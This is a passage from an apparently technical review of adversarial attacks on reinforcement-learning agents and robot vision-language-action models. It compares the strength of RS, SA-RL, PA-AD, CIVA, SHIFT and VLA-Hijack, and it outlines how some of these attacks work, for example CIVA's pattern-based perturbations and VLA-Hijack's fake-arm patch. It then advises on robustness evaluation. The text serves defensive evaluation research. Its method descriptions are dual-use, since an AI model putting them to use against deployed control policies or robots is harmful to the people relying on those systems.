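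### Which attack is strongest?

The two papers together cover 33 combinations of training method and task, all on HalfCheetah, Hopper or Walker2d. For each combination, they report the lowest return that each of RS, SA-RL and PA-AD achieved at the same budget. The next table shows how far an evaluator who used only one of these attacks would have overestimated the lowest return found by any of the three.

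| Attack used alone | Times strongest | Average overestimate | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 17 | 214 | 1,064 |
| SA-RL | 12 | 212 | 3,077 |
| PA-AD | 4 | 225 | 2,113 |

RS did the most damage in about half the cases, but in the others it sometimes did far less damage than the strongest attack. Relying on RS alone would therefore have caused almost the same average error as relying on SA-RL or PA-AD alone. The averages also depend heavily on the PA-ATLA victim on Walker2d, which accounts for nearly half of SA-RL's total error. Without that victim, SA-RL would be the best single choice, with an average overestimate of 123 points.

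Using two attacks reduces the error considerably. RS and SA-RL together would have overestimated the lowest return by only 43 points on average, with about a third of the computation that all three attacks need. But they would have missed one serious weakness. On Walker2d, a victim trained with the RaC-Mono method kept a return of 2667 under RS and 3108 under SA-RL, but only 1603 under PA-AD. An evaluator with limited resources could reasonably drop PA-AD on tasks with this few inputs, but would risk missing a weakness like this one.

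These counts may even understate how well RS does. In one of the two papers, Andam and colleagues first tested candidate victims against 40 RS attackers and discarded the victims that did poorly, which removed some of those most vulnerable to RS.

The Advis paper does not always follow its own advice. Its additional tests on victims trained with another algorithm, and at other budgets, use only RS. Testing with RS alone can overstate robustness, since in the main results on Walker2d the Advis victim's return was 1,034 points higher under RS than under SA-RL.

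### A gradient attack on agents with memory

*CIVA* reports a single-level attack that did more damage to DreamerV3 agents than several other attacks, including one labelled PA-AD. These agents act on an internal memory built from a series of images. Perturbing a single image may therefore have little effect, and perturbations that point in different directions from frame to frame may partly cancel out.

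CIVA tries to keep pushing in consistent directions:

1. Before the attack, it collects 600 perturbations by running eight PGD steps on each of 600 frames. Each perturbation lowers the value that the agent's critic assigns to the image.
2. It uses singular value decomposition to find the 32 image patterns that best account for these perturbations.
3. During the attack, it adjusts only the strengths of these 32 patterns instead of all 12,288 pixel values. It also blends the new strengths with those from the previous frame, giving 75% of the weight to the old ones.

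The table compares average scores on a walking task and on Pong, with a budget of 24/255.

| Attack | Walking | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 |
| MAD | 935 | 7 |
| DAPGD | 773 | 19 |
| "PA-AD" | 787 | 17 |
| One fixed pattern for all frames | 731 | 18 |
| CIVA | 704 | 3 |

MAD was the weakest attack on the walking task and the second strongest on Pong, while DAPGD was the weakest on Pong. Both maximise a distance between the same two action distributions, so differences this large probably reflect solver settings or chance as well as the choice of distance. Each result is supposed to be an average over five episodes, but all the attacked Pong scores are whole numbers, which would be unlikely if the scores varied between episodes.

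An ablation on the walking task helps explain CIVA's success. Ordinary PGD on all the pixels, with the same critic, lowered the score to 832, while using the 32 patterns without blending lowered it to 697. Every combination of the patterns is also a possible perturbation of the pixels, so restricting the attack to them cannot, in principle, make it stronger. The restriction helps either because eight PGD steps are too few to search all the pixels well, or because lowering the critic's value in each frame may not cause long-term damage, since an agent can still act sensibly when the critic's value is low.

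The results show that a gradient attack can improve without a learned attacker, but not that it beats SA-RL, which the comparison omits, or the original PA-AD, which differs from the baseline of that name. The budget is also about 470 times the one Sun and colleagues used to reduce a DQN agent to the worst possible Pong score, which raises doubts about how strong any of these attacks are. Either DreamerV3 is far more robust than DQN, or much stronger attacks on it remain to be found.

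### When the budget is the real limit

Even the strongest attack within a perturbation budget may miss realistic dangers. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car approaching a crosswalk. Shifting each pixel by up to 15 levels out of 255 leaves the pedestrian visible under a layer of noise. Removing the pedestrian from the image can fool the driving policy more easily, but some pixels must change by far more than that.

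This difference matters for defences based on diffusion models, which learn to produce realistic images by removing noise. One such defence, DP-DQN, cleans each observation before a cautious policy acts on it. Small pixel changes look like noise, so the defence can remove much of their effect.

SHIFT, an attack by Sun, Liu and colleagues, uses a diffusion model to create false images that look real. The model learns from ordinary play to predict the next image from the preceding images and actions. During the attack, gradients from the victim's $Q$ values steer each new image towards one that causes a bad action, and a second network keeps the image realistic. SHIFT-O bases each false image on what has really happened, while SHIFT-I bases it on the false images the agent has already seen, so that the agent follows a consistent but imaginary sequence of events.

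The comparison uses a DP-DQN agent playing Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. Structural similarity measures how closely the false image resembles the true one, and it equals 1 when the images are identical.

| Attack | Score | Actions changed | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.997 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.746 |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | 30.8 | 6.5% | 0.996 |
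| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 0.589 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.824 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 |

At a budget of 15/255, the learned attacker did no more damage than PGD. Rotating the image by one degree, without any optimisation, did more damage than either. SHIFT has no learned attacker that plans ahead, and it computes gradients for one action at a time, so its advantage over PA-AD comes from the different changes it is allowed to make. SHIFT's images also look more like the true ones by this measure. In a game such as Freeway, moving or removing a car alters only a small part of the image.

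The direct comparison covers one game and one defence, and its outcome may depend on how the weaker attacks, PGD and PA-AD, dealt with that defence. If they perturbed the policy's input without accounting for the cleaning step, versions that accounted for it might do better. The comparison therefore does not show that diffusion-based defences can withstand every attack within the budget.

The ranking of the defences also depended on which changes the attack was allowed to make. Under SHIFT-I, the DP-DQN agent scored 10.6, slightly below an undefended agent at 12.2, while an agent trained with SA-PPO's type of penalty scored 19.4. A defence that reconstructs the true state from recent images has little accurate information to use when all of those images are false.

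SHIFT-I gives the attacker a lot of control. In a version that Sun, Liu and colleagues describe as attacking 25% of the time steps, the DP-DQN agent's score fell further, to 7.4. But the agent still saw imaginary images at the other steps, where the attacker only stopped steering them towards bad actions. Much of the damage may therefore come from hiding the true game from the agent. Showing the agent imaginary images without ever steering them would measure that effect.

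### A picture of a robot arm as a baseline

A plain picture can also be a useful test of optimised patches. Fu and colleagues built VLA-Hijack on the idea that a robot model must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. The attack weakens the features of the real arm and makes the patch resemble another arm. It switches every five steps between matching the patch to words such as "robot" and "claw" and matching it to the visual features of the real arm.

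Patches built from recordings of real robots were tested on 12 models in the LIBERO simulator. Without a patch, the models failed 13% of their tasks on average. The best earlier optimised attack raised the failure rate to 21%, a plain picture of a robot arm raised it to 23%, and VLA-Hijack raised it to 64%. Comparing the earlier attack only with random noise, which gave 16%, would have made it look more useful than it was.

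VLA-Hijack, which optimises only the patch, is another successful single-level attack. Its experiments do not include UPA-RFAS, so they do not show which of the two transfers better. The average also covers very different results across victims. With the patch, failure rates were nearly 100% on the four OpenVLA models and averaged 74% on UniVLA, but were only 18% on CronusVLA, which failed 8% of the time without a patch.

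### What a sound evaluation reports

A robustness score means little unless the report states the size and type of the attacker's perturbation budget, whether the attacker knew the weights and the defence, and how often it could act. The evaluation should also test the policy on at least one realistic change outside that budget, such as a small rotation or a missing object, because a policy can resist every small pixel change and still fail under these.

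The attacks should include a gradient attack on the whole action distribution, a value-based attack such as RS, and a learned attacker. SA-RL is a reasonable learned attacker when the policy's input is a few dozen sensor readings, and PA-AD is reasonable when the input is an image. Scores with no attack, with random noise and with an unoptimised change show how much the optimisation contributes. Each attack should account for any cleaning or detection step in the defence.

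Evaluators should tune every attack separately for every victim, and report the settings they searched, the number of seeds and the computation used. A graph of the lowest return against the number of attackers tried would show whether further searching is still finding stronger attacks. Evaluators can also vary the budget, since a larger budget can never make the strongest attack weaker. If the measured return is higher at a larger budget by more than chance can explain, the search at that budget has missed a stronger attack.

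The strongest attacker needs a second test on new episodes to remove the bias introduced by selecting the lowest average return. Suppose 2,328 attackers are equally strong and the victim's return has a standard deviation of about 1,000 points across episodes. With 1,000 episodes per attacker, each average has a standard error of about 32 points, and the lowest of the 2,328 averages would typically be about 110 points too low by chance.

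The report should describe the resulting figure as the lowest return found. Claiming that no attack within the budget can reduce the return further requires a proof. Methods that calculate guaranteed limits on a network's output can sometimes provide one, as they did for the BankHeist agent whose actions almost never changed within a budget of 1/255. If the guaranteed return is well below the lowest return found, the report should give both, because the true worst case may lie anywhere between them.
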